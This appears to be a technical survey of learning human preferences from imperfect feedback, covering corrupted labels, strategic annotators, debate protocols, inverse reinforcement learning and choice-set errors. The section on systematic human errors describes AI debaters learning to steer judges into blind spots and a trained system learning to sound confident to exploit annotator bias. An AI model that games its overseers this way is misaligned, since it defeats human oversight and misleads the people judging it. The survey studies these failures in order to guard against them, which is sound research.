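The theorem bounds the regret. In each round, the system loses the difference between how often the ideal judge would prefer the best policy's output to the reference and how often the judge would prefer the system's own. Regret is the total of these losses. In its simplest form the theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the system knows how its environment responds to its actions, that the sources answer independently once they see the same pair, and that the system has a correct upper limit on ω. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

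regret ≤ d × √(K ÷ M) + d × ω

Setting ω = αK and dividing by K gives an average loss per round of d ÷ √(KM) + dα. Adding rounds or annotators shrinks the first term but doesn't affect the second, which is proportional to α.

The algorithm achieves this bound by giving less weight to comparisons it is still very uncertain about, so a few wrong answers there cannot change the estimate much. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that weights all answers equally has a regret of about ω√K. With 10,000 rounds, one annotator and ω = 10, that is around 1,000, compared with 110 for the weighted method (taking d = 1 and ignoring constants).

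No algorithm can avoid the ω term, as an example with two policies shows. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one policy to the reference 60% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every annotator answers by tossing a coin. Each annotator is off by 0.1 when the better policy is in use and by nothing otherwise, so over 10,000 rounds ω is at most 1,000. The answers contain no information about which policy is better, so any learner loses at least 500 in one of the two possible cases, however many such annotators it uses.

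More annotators help only while ω is below about √(K ÷ M). With one annotator, this threshold is about 1% for 10,000 rounds and 0.1% for a million. Above it, the errors dominate, and extra labels don't help in the worst case.

The budget is also hard to check, because nobody observes the ideal judge. If ω is larger than the limit the designers chose, the guarantee no longer holds, and the only bound left is the trivial one that regret cannot exceed K. Another approach is to compute how much corruption a conclusion could withstand and let readers decide whether that much is plausible. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) does this for Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two models. It certified some rankings against about 2,000 forged votes, but could not certify GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same way. An altered vote counts about twice as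 much as a forged one, since it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

### A language model trained on reversed labels

Luo and colleagues tested how much a fixed share of wrong labels hurts in practice. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 human-style comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset, after reversing 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answers more probable and treats every label as correct.

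The paper's method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight. A label with weight 1 counts in full, one with weight ½ has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as the opposite label. The weight drops when the partly trained model's predictions strongly contradict the label. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred each model's answers to those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, averaged over three runs.

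| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO, told the true share | n/a | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, an earlier method, also uses the model's disagreement with each label. The performance of both methods stayed steady while ordinary DPO got much worse. Knowing the true share of reversed labels helped less than judging labels one by one.

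Part of the gain does not come from repairing labels, because both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, and at most half of the labels it flagged had actually been reversed. The theorem also doesn't cover the settings that worked best. The experiment is therefore evidence that language models can tolerate random errors better than the worst-case theory suggests, but it only weakly supports the theory's explanation of why.

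The label errors were also random, which is the easiest kind to handle. In separate simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the label errors to a feature of the answers that was unrelated to people's true preferences. With correct labels, the error in the direction of the learned preferences was 0.15. With random reversals, the best of seven methods had an error of 0.37. With reversals tied to the feature, the best had an error of 0.57, and ordinary DPO had 0.59.

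### Annotators with an interest in the result

Annotators may also misreport their preferences on purpose to make the trained system suit them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper, applies Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's result that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for voting against their true preferences.

Suppose three people would honestly rate an answer 4, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the learner takes the average, 5.67. The third person can report 10 instead, which raises the average to 6.67, much closer to the 7 they wanted. The median is 6 whether they report 7 or 10. If people only want the result to be near their own rating, they gain nothing by exaggerating when the learner uses the median.

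Methods for training language models are more vulnerable. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two methods designed for people with differing preferences and proves that annotators can gain by misreporting under either one. Under one of them, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, reduce the total benefit to almost nothing, even though a policy with close to the maximum benefit was available.

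A limit on the corrupted share is a poor model of people who answer strategically. It allows them to answer in ways that would not serve their interests, which makes the guarantee weaker than it has to be. It also assumes that most people are honest, even though everybody has a reason to exaggerate if the rule rewards exaggeration. Finally, the contamination model defines errors relative to one true reward, and people who disagree about what they want may not share one.

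### Errors that a trained system can seek out

The most serious objection is that people make the same mistakes on the same kinds of question, and a system trained on their approval can learn which questions those are. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute describes this problem for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue over a claim and a person judges.

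Irving begins with an assumption much like the corrupted share, that people are wrong on at most a share α of questions, without our knowing which ones. This could be a share of the questions people normally meet, or of the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. If people are wrong about 1% of everyday questions, trained debaters might still steer nearly every debate into that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong almost every time even though the assumption was true.

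The same difficulty affects Shi and colleagues' budget, which has to hold for any comparisons the system generates. If an annotator overrates answers that sound confident, they use little of the budget at first, when few answers do. Once the system learns to sound confident, the annotator errs in every round, ω grows in proportion to K, and the theorem allows a constant loss per round throughout training.

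Irving proposes a debate rule that allows for errors in the judge's answers. One debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose any set containing at most a share α of questions and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors on any such set. The set is too large for Bob to write out, so a frozen copy of him decides, one question at a time, whether a question belongs to it. Sampling questions then checks that the copy doesn't include too many. The rule still requires knowing which distribution of questions to sample from.

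Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, also penalise fragile arguments. In their example, Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption. If she says that 66 do but most don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking a single paper. If she says that 50 do, one error overturns her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under their rules, Bob wins by showing that an argument is as fragile as the second. Their proof covers false statements by the debaters but takes the person's verdict on the final, simplest question as given, so it offers no protection where the person has a blind spot.

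Some blind spots may matter even before the debaters exploit them. Irving notes in a later comment that human bias can corrupt the underlying reasoning that a debate is meant to shorten. He gives the example of using AI to automate safety research, where people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

Debate can correct some mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries in which about half of the judges started out with a wrong general belief. The human judges revised their judgments during the debate, but the AI judges largely did not. Developers who replace human annotators with cheaper models may therefore lose this correction.

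A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could set α when many questions have no known right answer to check people against. The same reader doubted that many arguments would survive the rule. If the debate is about whether a particular program halts, the questions that bear on it are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite every one of them.

One reply was to compare people's answers with those of larger teams of experts who have more time, which would give a rough estimate of α if the distribution of questions were known. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) similarly suggests using past performance, and gives each data point its own error rate instead of a single α. The other reply was to raise α until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This yields the largest α at which the system still makes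 progress, which may be smaller than the share of questions that people get wrong.

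## What can be inferred as more kinds of demonstrator are admitted

A limit on the corrupted share still relies on an intent model for everybody else's answers. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who study demonstrations, have asked how far they can loosen that model before they can no longer tell from behaviour what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from somebody's policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy that earns the most reward under a given reward function.

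Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which a demonstrator of the assumed kind could have behaved as this one did. The set grows as designers allow for a wider range of demonstrators. Most theorists in this field assume that the learner knows the person's policy exactly, as it would after unlimited observation, so the remaining ambiguity does not come from a shortage of data.

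### Two actions and one demonstrator

Suppose a person can take one of two actions, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1, and always takes the first. A machine then has to choose between the same two actions on the person's behalf.

If the designers assume that the person acts optimally, r₁ must be at least as large as r₂, and a machine that copies the person loses nothing. If they allow the person to fall short of the best reward by up to ε, r₂ may exceed r₁ by up to ε, and copying can lose that much. With ε = 0.2, for example, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.7 are possible. If they allow any person, including one who always picks the worse action, every pair of rewards remains possible and copying can lose up to 1.

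| Who the demonstrator may be | Rewards that remain possible | Most that copying can lose | Most that the best random mixture can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody optimal | r₁ ≥ r₂, half of all pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody within 0.2 of optimal | r₁ ≥ r₂ − 0.2, 68% of all pairs | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Anyone | All pairs | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last column, the machine copies the person with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ε) and otherwise takes the other action, so its worst average loss is the same whichever action is better. If the person may be anyone, no strategy has a lower worst average loss than choosing each action with probability 1/2.

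The guarantee weakens gradually as ε grows, whereas a small change in the likelihood threshold could remove a bound on the time to learn. Here the machine only has to avoid a large loss, not identify what the person wants.

Copying an imperfect demonstrator can be riskier than acting differently. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert who takes the top of two routes. Under one possible reward, the top route earns 100 and the bottom route 90. Under another, the top route earns 70 and the bottom route 90. If the expert's route may earn up to 25 less than the best route, both rewards are possible, so the bottom route guarantees 90 while copying the expert guarantees only 70. Huang and colleagues show how to compute the policy with the best guarantee efficiently when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method also combines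 experts who worked in different environments, each of whom rules out some rewards.

### Taking the reward to a new situation

Designers who want to learn a reward function, rather than just copy the person, usually want it for situations the demonstrator never faced. Suppose the example has a third action, and the machine has to act where the first is unavailable. An optimal person's choices show only that the first action is better than the other two, so the machine cannot tell which of those two is better. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a wrong choice loses at most 1, but if rewards are unbounded, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

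Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, examine this problem for three kinds of demonstrator: one who acts optimally, one who is noisily rational, and one who seeks as much reward as possible while keeping their actions as random as possible (the maximum causal entropy model). They assume the designers know which kind the demonstrator is. A noisily rational person reveals more than an optimal one, since the frequencies of their less preferred actions show how much they value each. But when a task has several steps, any amount of reward can be moved from one step to another without changing the behaviour. The feasible set of rewards is therefore unbounded for all three kinds, and every policy the machine might choose has infinite worst-case loss in a new environment, unless the designers also limit the size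 of the rewards.

The choice of limit also matters, because treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies over others before anyone has demonstrated anything. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct a range of rewards that gives equal weight to every policy the person might demonstrate, and average the feasible rewards within it. For a noisily rational person, the averaged reward of an action is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the person's most common action. If someone takes actions a, m and b 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the averaged rewards are 0, −0.69 and −1.79.

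If the demonstrator is of the assumed kind, a machine that plans with this reward acts optimally in the original environment. In a new environment, it tends to repeat whatever the demonstrator did most, as Lazzati and Metelli saw in small grid worlds with the directions of movement reversed. The method minimises the average loss over the rewards in the range but gives no guarantee for the worst of them.

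### A demonstrator who may plan in any way

If the two-action demonstrator may be anyone, their behaviour rules out no rewards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves the same for any number of situations and actions. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So an observer who sees only the policy, and who allows for any planner, cannot rule out any reward.

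More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows the policy perfectly. Watching the person in more environments resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann add a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss. The coin toss in the two-action case is an example.

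The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the policy.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
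- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever has the lowest.

An explanation of a policy is a planner and a reward, and a few more lines of code that run the planner on the reward will produce the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a few lines, so none is much longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

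A realistic explanation would have to include, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it must be longer, but only as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation. They also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could be designed in which the realistic explanation was a single character.

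Even a simple, realistic explanation of a person's behavior would have a mirror image. Negating the reward, and having the planner negate it again, leaves the policy unchanged. One version describes a person who mostly gets what they want, and the other describes a person who wants the opposite and mostly fails. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts this with rival scientific theories that make identical predictions, where the choice makes no practical difference. Here, a machine that acted on the wrong reward would work against the person.

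### Ways of restricting the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the obvious objection that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They answer that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. They call them "normative assumptions" and hope that a few weak ones will be enough.

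One such assumption limits how far the person may fall short, which excludes the worst mirror images. If the limit ε is 0.2, a person who always takes the first action cannot value the second 0.8 more. No value of ε excludes the explanations that the person wants nothing or wants exactly what they do. These do little harm if the machine guards against every reward in the feasible set, since it can still copy the person and lose at most ε. But a machine that picks one reward from the set could settle on "wants nothing" and have no reason to prefer either action. Observation also cannot confirm the value of ε, since a person who falls 0.5 short under one reward is optimal under another.

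Another reply is to model people's mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between researchers who add known biases to the model by hand and researchers who try to learn the model from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and found this difficult without prior knowledge. It also reports that Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed in 2021 that a learner that already knows what type of irrationality a person has can infer the reward better than it could from an optimal demonstrator.

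### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) covers groups of people, none of whom has to be optimal. The theory assumes nothing about their mistakes except a declared limit on how far each person falls short of optimal. The feasible set contains the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit, so adding a person can shrink this set but not enlarge it.

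All the theorems assume that the caps are true, because a cap that is too low could rule out the real reward. The theorems then offer the following:

- A new person is sure to shrink the set if their cap is below a certain ratio. The ratio is the share of time they spend on situations and actions that nobody else has demonstrated, divided by the number of situation-action pairs already demonstrated. For a 10% share and 100 pairs, the cap has to be below 0.001, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to one.
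- If one person, or a mixture of them, behaves almost optimally and has a small cap, then the optimal policy is nearly the best under every reward left in the set. It falls short by at most the difference in behaviour plus the cap.
- If nobody behaves almost optimally, the group can still pin down the reward to within δ. For every reward that would make the optimal policy fall short by more than δ, some person has to expose the error, and that person's real shortfall under a correct reward has to be within δ of their cap.

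Because of the last condition, a correct but loose cap may not help. The guarantee also cannot improve on the smallest cap, however many people join the group. For example, a reward could be the same for everything except for a small bonus, equal to the smallest cap, on something the optimal policy never does. Nobody in the group can fall short by more than the bonus under this reward, so their behavior cannot rule it out, yet the optimal policy falls short by the full bonus.

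Kim and colleagues tested their method in a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, using demonstrators who each knew the right choice at only one portal and had a cap of 0.1. The amount by which the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method based on the noisily rational model, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method treats frequent actions as good, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

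The result of 0.043 is better than the caps alone can guarantee, so some of the method's success comes from how it picks one reward from the set. It chooses the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy. The designers must know or assume that the demonstrators are much better than this baseline, which adds another assumption about the people.

The researchers also trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems, using demonstrations from five demonstrators, each limited to one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred a correct solution to a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with 64% with one demonstrator. The standard method averaged 32%, worse than guessing. When the caps are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching the results, but then the theorems no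 longer apply.

### Assuming something about the reward instead

Designers can also restrict the reward instead of the person. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for a machine that learns to answer questions from expert answers, as language models do in one stage of their training. A demonstrator assumption puts the expert's policy on a known list and allows any reward, while a reward assumption puts the reward on a known list and allows any expert. For a mathematics problem, it is easier to list the possible standards for a correct solution than every way an expert might write one.

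If the expert is always right, assuming a list of possible rewards is weaker than assuming a list of possible experts. Each expert defines a reward that counts an answer as correct when that expert might give it, so any list of experts yields a list of rewards that is at most as long. But a single reward with many correct answers allows for an enormous number of experts.

Under this assumption, a learner can do nearly as well as the expert. When the expert is always right, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the length of the list, and that number rises gradually as the expert gets worse. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the learner does not have to recover the reward. If the expert always gave the worst answer, the assumption would still hold, and a learner that did equally badly would satisfy the guarantee.

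The usual training method, which makes the expert's answers as probable as possible, can fail here. Suppose only the answer 0 is correct under one reward, and both 0 and 1 are correct under another. The first is the true reward, so the expert always answers 0. The second reward also fits these answers, so the trained model may answer 1 on a new question.

Joshi and colleagues give a learner that avoids this. Each reward on the list starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose supporting rewards have the most total weight. After seeing the expert's answer, it discards every reward under which that answer is wrong and doubles the weight of every reward under which the expert's answer is right and its own is wrong. The total weight never rises, because the rewards supporting the learner's answer had at least as much weight as those supporting the expert's. Each answer that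 is wrong under the true reward doubles that reward's weight, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes on a list of N rewards.

With 1,000 possible rewards, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, whatever the questions are. This worst-case guarantee allows the expert to give any correct answer, however unlikely, so its admissible set contains every correct answer. The proof that an unrestricted person can block learning does not apply, because this expert is assumed never to give wrong answers and the learner does not have to identify the true reward.

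### Small errors in the model of the person

No intent model is exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which errors in the model matter. They measure the distance between the true and inferred rewards from 0, when the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

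When the policy is known, an error in the rationality parameter β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. For example, a person with β = 1 and a reward gap of 2 behaves just like one with β = 2 and a gap of 1.

An error in the assumed discount rate, which sets how much less the person values a reward that comes a step later, can reverse the person's preference. Suppose a person's choices show that they value a direct route at 1 and a two-step route at 0.9. They value a reward one step later at 90% of an immediate one, but the designers assume 95%. The learner then accepts any rewards for the two steps that satisfy first + 0.95 × second = 0.9, such as 10 and −9.58. At the person's real discount rate, these are worth 10 − 0.9 × 9.58 = 1.38, so the inferred reward ranks the longer route above the direct one. A smaller error can have the same effect if the rewards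 are larger.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error about the discount rate or about how the world responds to actions, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result about how the world responds to every policy that can be derived from the optimal long-run values of actions. Skalse and Abate also cite Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who found that errors about the available options can be catastrophic.

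Even with a correct model of the person, a small estimation error can reverse the inferred ranking of two options when the person is nearly indifferent between them. This happens, for example, if they choose one option 51% of the time and the learner estimates 49%.

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They prove that, for any demonstrations with continuous actions, a person could be as close as one likes to the assumed model and still have a reward far from the inferred one. But the construction is contrived, since this person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the demonstrations.

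They also prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. Their main condition is that once an action has become less likely as the reward for something rises, raising that reward further cannot make it more likely again. Skalse and Abate object that the theorem also assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true.

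The bound is also loose. Suppose there are four actions, rewards go up to 1, and the designers assume a discount rate of 0.90 when the true rate is 0.89. Hong and colleagues' formula then allows a divergence of 7.3, at which the model could assign the person's typical action a probability more than a thousand times too low.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over events, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. In every case, the error in the inferred reward fell as the model matched the behaviour more closely, and no small error in the model led to a very wrong reward.

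The disagreement is largely about which rewards the learner considers. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and compare only how policies are ranked, so they treat a reversal between two almost equally good policies as serious. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the reward depended on a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. If no reward on the two-step route could be larger than 1 in size, the wrong discount rate would change the route's value by at most 0.05, too little to reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the rewards to avoid their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

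## The options the person was choosing from

Adding actions to the admissible set is always cautious, because the guarantee then covers more people. This isn't true of the choice set, the options the learner assumes the person had. Adding an option the person never had can make the learner more confident, less confident, or confident in a wrong conclusion. Two studies from 2020 gave opposite advice on whether it is better to include too many options or too few.

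### Options that nobody listed

In the noisily rational model, rewards are turned into probabilities by dividing by a sum over every option in the choice set. The learner sees which option the person chose but usually has to guess what the other options were.

Jeon and colleagues call the choice set explicit when the person sees the options listed, as in a comparison, and implicit when they don't, as in a demonstration. An implicit set can be very informative. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but it can infer that it should move, because a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. They note that nobody observes an implicit set, so the learner may assume the wrong one.

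Researchers often assume that the person could have done anything. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) assumes that a person giving a demonstration chose from every possible trajectory. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption at each step, comparing each action in a demonstration with every other action in the model.

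### A cup of coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints and the person is not skilled with the joystick, so the best they can do is avoid turning the cup over completely. If the robot assumes they could have kept the cup level, it wrongly concludes that they wanted to spill coffee.

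An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the possible demonstrations spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the coffee, and the person can manage only the last two. They want the cup upright, so they spill 75%. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the reward is the share of coffee left in the cup or the share spilled. With β = 5, the robot's belief that the person wants the cup upright depends on the choice set it assumes, as follows.

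| Demonstrations the robot thinks were possible | Belief in "upright" after one demonstration | After three identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8% | 0.06% |
| Spilling 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% | 98% |
| Spilling 75% only | 50% | 50% |

More demonstrations make the robot that assumes the largest set of options more certain of the wrong goal. The robot that assumes the smallest set learns nothing, because a person with only one option would take it whatever they wanted.

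Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern is general when the person is perfectly rational, always taking the best option available, and the robot's choice set includes whatever the person did. The robot discards every reward under which the person's choice is not the best option in the set, so adding options can only rule out more rewards. A robot that overestimates what the person can do is therefore at least as confident as one that knows the true choice set, and in the worst case it becomes certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates what the person can do is at most as confident, and in the worst case it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey conclude that it is safer to underestimate.

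A robot that waits for the person to show the true choice set may not see all of it, even after many demonstrations, because people who are trying to teach a task avoid bad demonstrations. If someone can only tilt the mug or flip it over, and β = 5, the chance that they flip it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot generate alternatives that the person could probably have managed. It adds small random errors to the demonstration and looks for similar motions that need fewer joystick commands or fewer changes of command. Many of these alternatives spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

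They tested this on simulated people with various limitations. One steered a point past lava that they could see only from nearby. Others reacted slowly while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, or could control only one of three race cars at a time. A robot that assumed any demonstration was possible became more confident than one that knew the true choice set, while robots that assumed smaller sets were less confident. The robot with the invented alternatives was better at recovering what the simulated person wanted.

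In the experiment with real people, ten students used a two-axis joystick to teach a robot arm with seven joints. The tasks were to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker precisely, and carry coffee. The researchers made each task harder, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved across the table. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the new method estimated the true reward more accurately than the two alternatives and produced better motions. The students also rated it significantly higher.

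The study was small, and every participant wanted something they could not demonstrate, which is the case the method is built for. It doesn't show what would happen with a skilled user who tilts the cup on purpose. The robot would compare that demonstration with clumsier ones too, and might correct a tilt the user wanted.

### Five kinds of mistake

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) begins with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will wrongly infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. Options a person doesn't notice are as unavailable to them as options they can't carry out.

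Freedman and colleagues sort the possible mistakes by whether the robot's assumed set is smaller than the person's real one, larger, or only partly the same, and by whether the person could have given the best demonstration in the two sets combined. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, since the robot can then detect that its set is wrong and switch to a safe fallback.

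Simulated people gave demonstrations in four grids of 400 squares, where the reward depended on reaching a goal, touching lava and the time taken. Each kind of mistake had 24 runs with random choice sets. Regret is how much worse the robot did than a robot with the correct choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Class | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Robot's assumed set | Robot's typical confidence | Average regret |
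|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly the same | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly the same | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The confidence results are the reverse of what Jonnavittula and Losey proved. Here, robots that assumed too small a set of human actions were overconfident, and robots that assumed too large a set were underconfident.

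The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, which follows from a theorem. If a person with options X is paired with a robot that assumes Y as often as the reverse, and the person would make the same choice from either set, then swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero.

The theorem doesn't apply to a designer who always errs in the same direction, because it holds only when errors in both directions are equally common. It also covers only the average regret. In A1 and A2, the standard deviation of the regret was 0.49, more than ten times the size of the mean.

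The worst class is B3, where the person cannot give the best demonstration and the options the robot assumes only partly overlap with the person's real ones. For example, a person might have only two routes, both long and through a lot of lava, and pick the slightly better one. If the robot's set contains that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the person's other route, the person seems to have picked the worst option, so the robot infers that they like lava and long journeys. One experimental run in this class had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the class average. The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did no harm.

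Assuming too large a set of options can also do harm in a realistic case. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so this person demonstrated a long route that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the better route, and its regret was 0.666.

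Freedman and colleagues nevertheless suggest erring towards a large set, because this makes the helpful class A2 more likely and the worst class B3 less likely.

### How an extra option can raise or lower confidence

Both results are possible because an extra option makes the person's actual choice less probable under every hypothesis, but by different proportions. The learner's belief moves towards the hypothesis under which the choice's probability fell by the smaller proportion.

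Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and β = 1. The person chooses between c and d. Under the first hypothesis c is worth 2 and d is worth 0, and under the second the values are swapped. The person picks c, which raises the learner's belief in the first hypothesis to 88%. If the learner wrongly thinks a third option was available, its belief also depends on what that option is worth.

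| Reward of the extra option under the first hypothesis | Under the second | Belief in the first after the person picks c |
|---|---|---|
| No extra option | No extra option | 88% |
| 2 | 0 | 81% |
| 0 | 2 | 93% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 0 | 31% |

Wrongly including an option that is attractive only under the first hypothesis makes the learner less sure of that hypothesis, since a person with those preferences might well have taken that option instead. Including an option attractive only under the second hypothesis has the opposite effect. An option worth the same under both changes nothing here, because it adds the same amount to two equal sums. If the extra option was available and the learner left it out, the errors are reversed.

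The last row corresponds to the cup of coffee. The extra option is far better than anything the person could do, and when they don't take it, the learner concludes they didn't want it. Adding several such options, or watching more demonstrations, makes the learner confident of the wrong hypothesis.

In Jonnavittula and Losey's proof, assuming too large a set of options can only make the robot overconfident. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, who always takes the best option, so extra options can only eliminate hypotheses. The robots in Freedman and colleagues' experiments allowed for some noise in people's choices, so an extra option could also make them less sure.

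The two studies agree more than their advice suggests. In both, the serious harm came when the robot assumed the person had options better than any they really had. Adding the person's own poor options to the robot's set turns Freedman and colleagues' worst class into a much milder one, and the clumsy alternatives that Jonnavittula and Losey generate have a similar effect. A designer should try to include the worse options that the person passed over and leave out the better ones that they couldn't reach or didn't notice, and the size of the set is a poor guide to whether it does this.

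### When the designer doesn't know the options

Economists have studied the same problem for decades, because they often see what people buy without knowing which options they considered. Using a smaller choice set than the true one is sometimes harmless. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (Guevara, 2022) explains a result that Daniel McFadden published in 1978. When the true set is too large to compute with, a researcher can keep the option the person chose and a few of the others. With enough data, the noisily rational model still gives the right preferences if the researcher picks the others at random with equal chances. If the chance of ending up with a particular set depends on which of its options the person chose, the researcher has to correct for that.

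Sampling saves computation but doesn't solve the robot's problem, since the researcher has to know the true set to sample from it. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot builds its alternatives from the demonstration itself, so a different demonstration would have produced a different set. These alternatives are designed to make the person look competent, so they aren't a neutral sample.

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) assume only that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options, two or more, and not that the researcher knows which ones. If there are five options and everyone considers at least three, nobody will choose their fourth or fifth favourite, because at least one of the three they consider is better. With this assumption, the data give a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. This resembles a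 worst-case guarantee, but over choice sets instead of actions.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households' choices of deductible (the part of a claim the household pays itself) for car collision insurance. The model can explain these choices only if more than three in four households considered just some of the deductibles on offer. The data are consistent with households having little aversion to risk, whereas earlier studies had reported implausibly high aversion.

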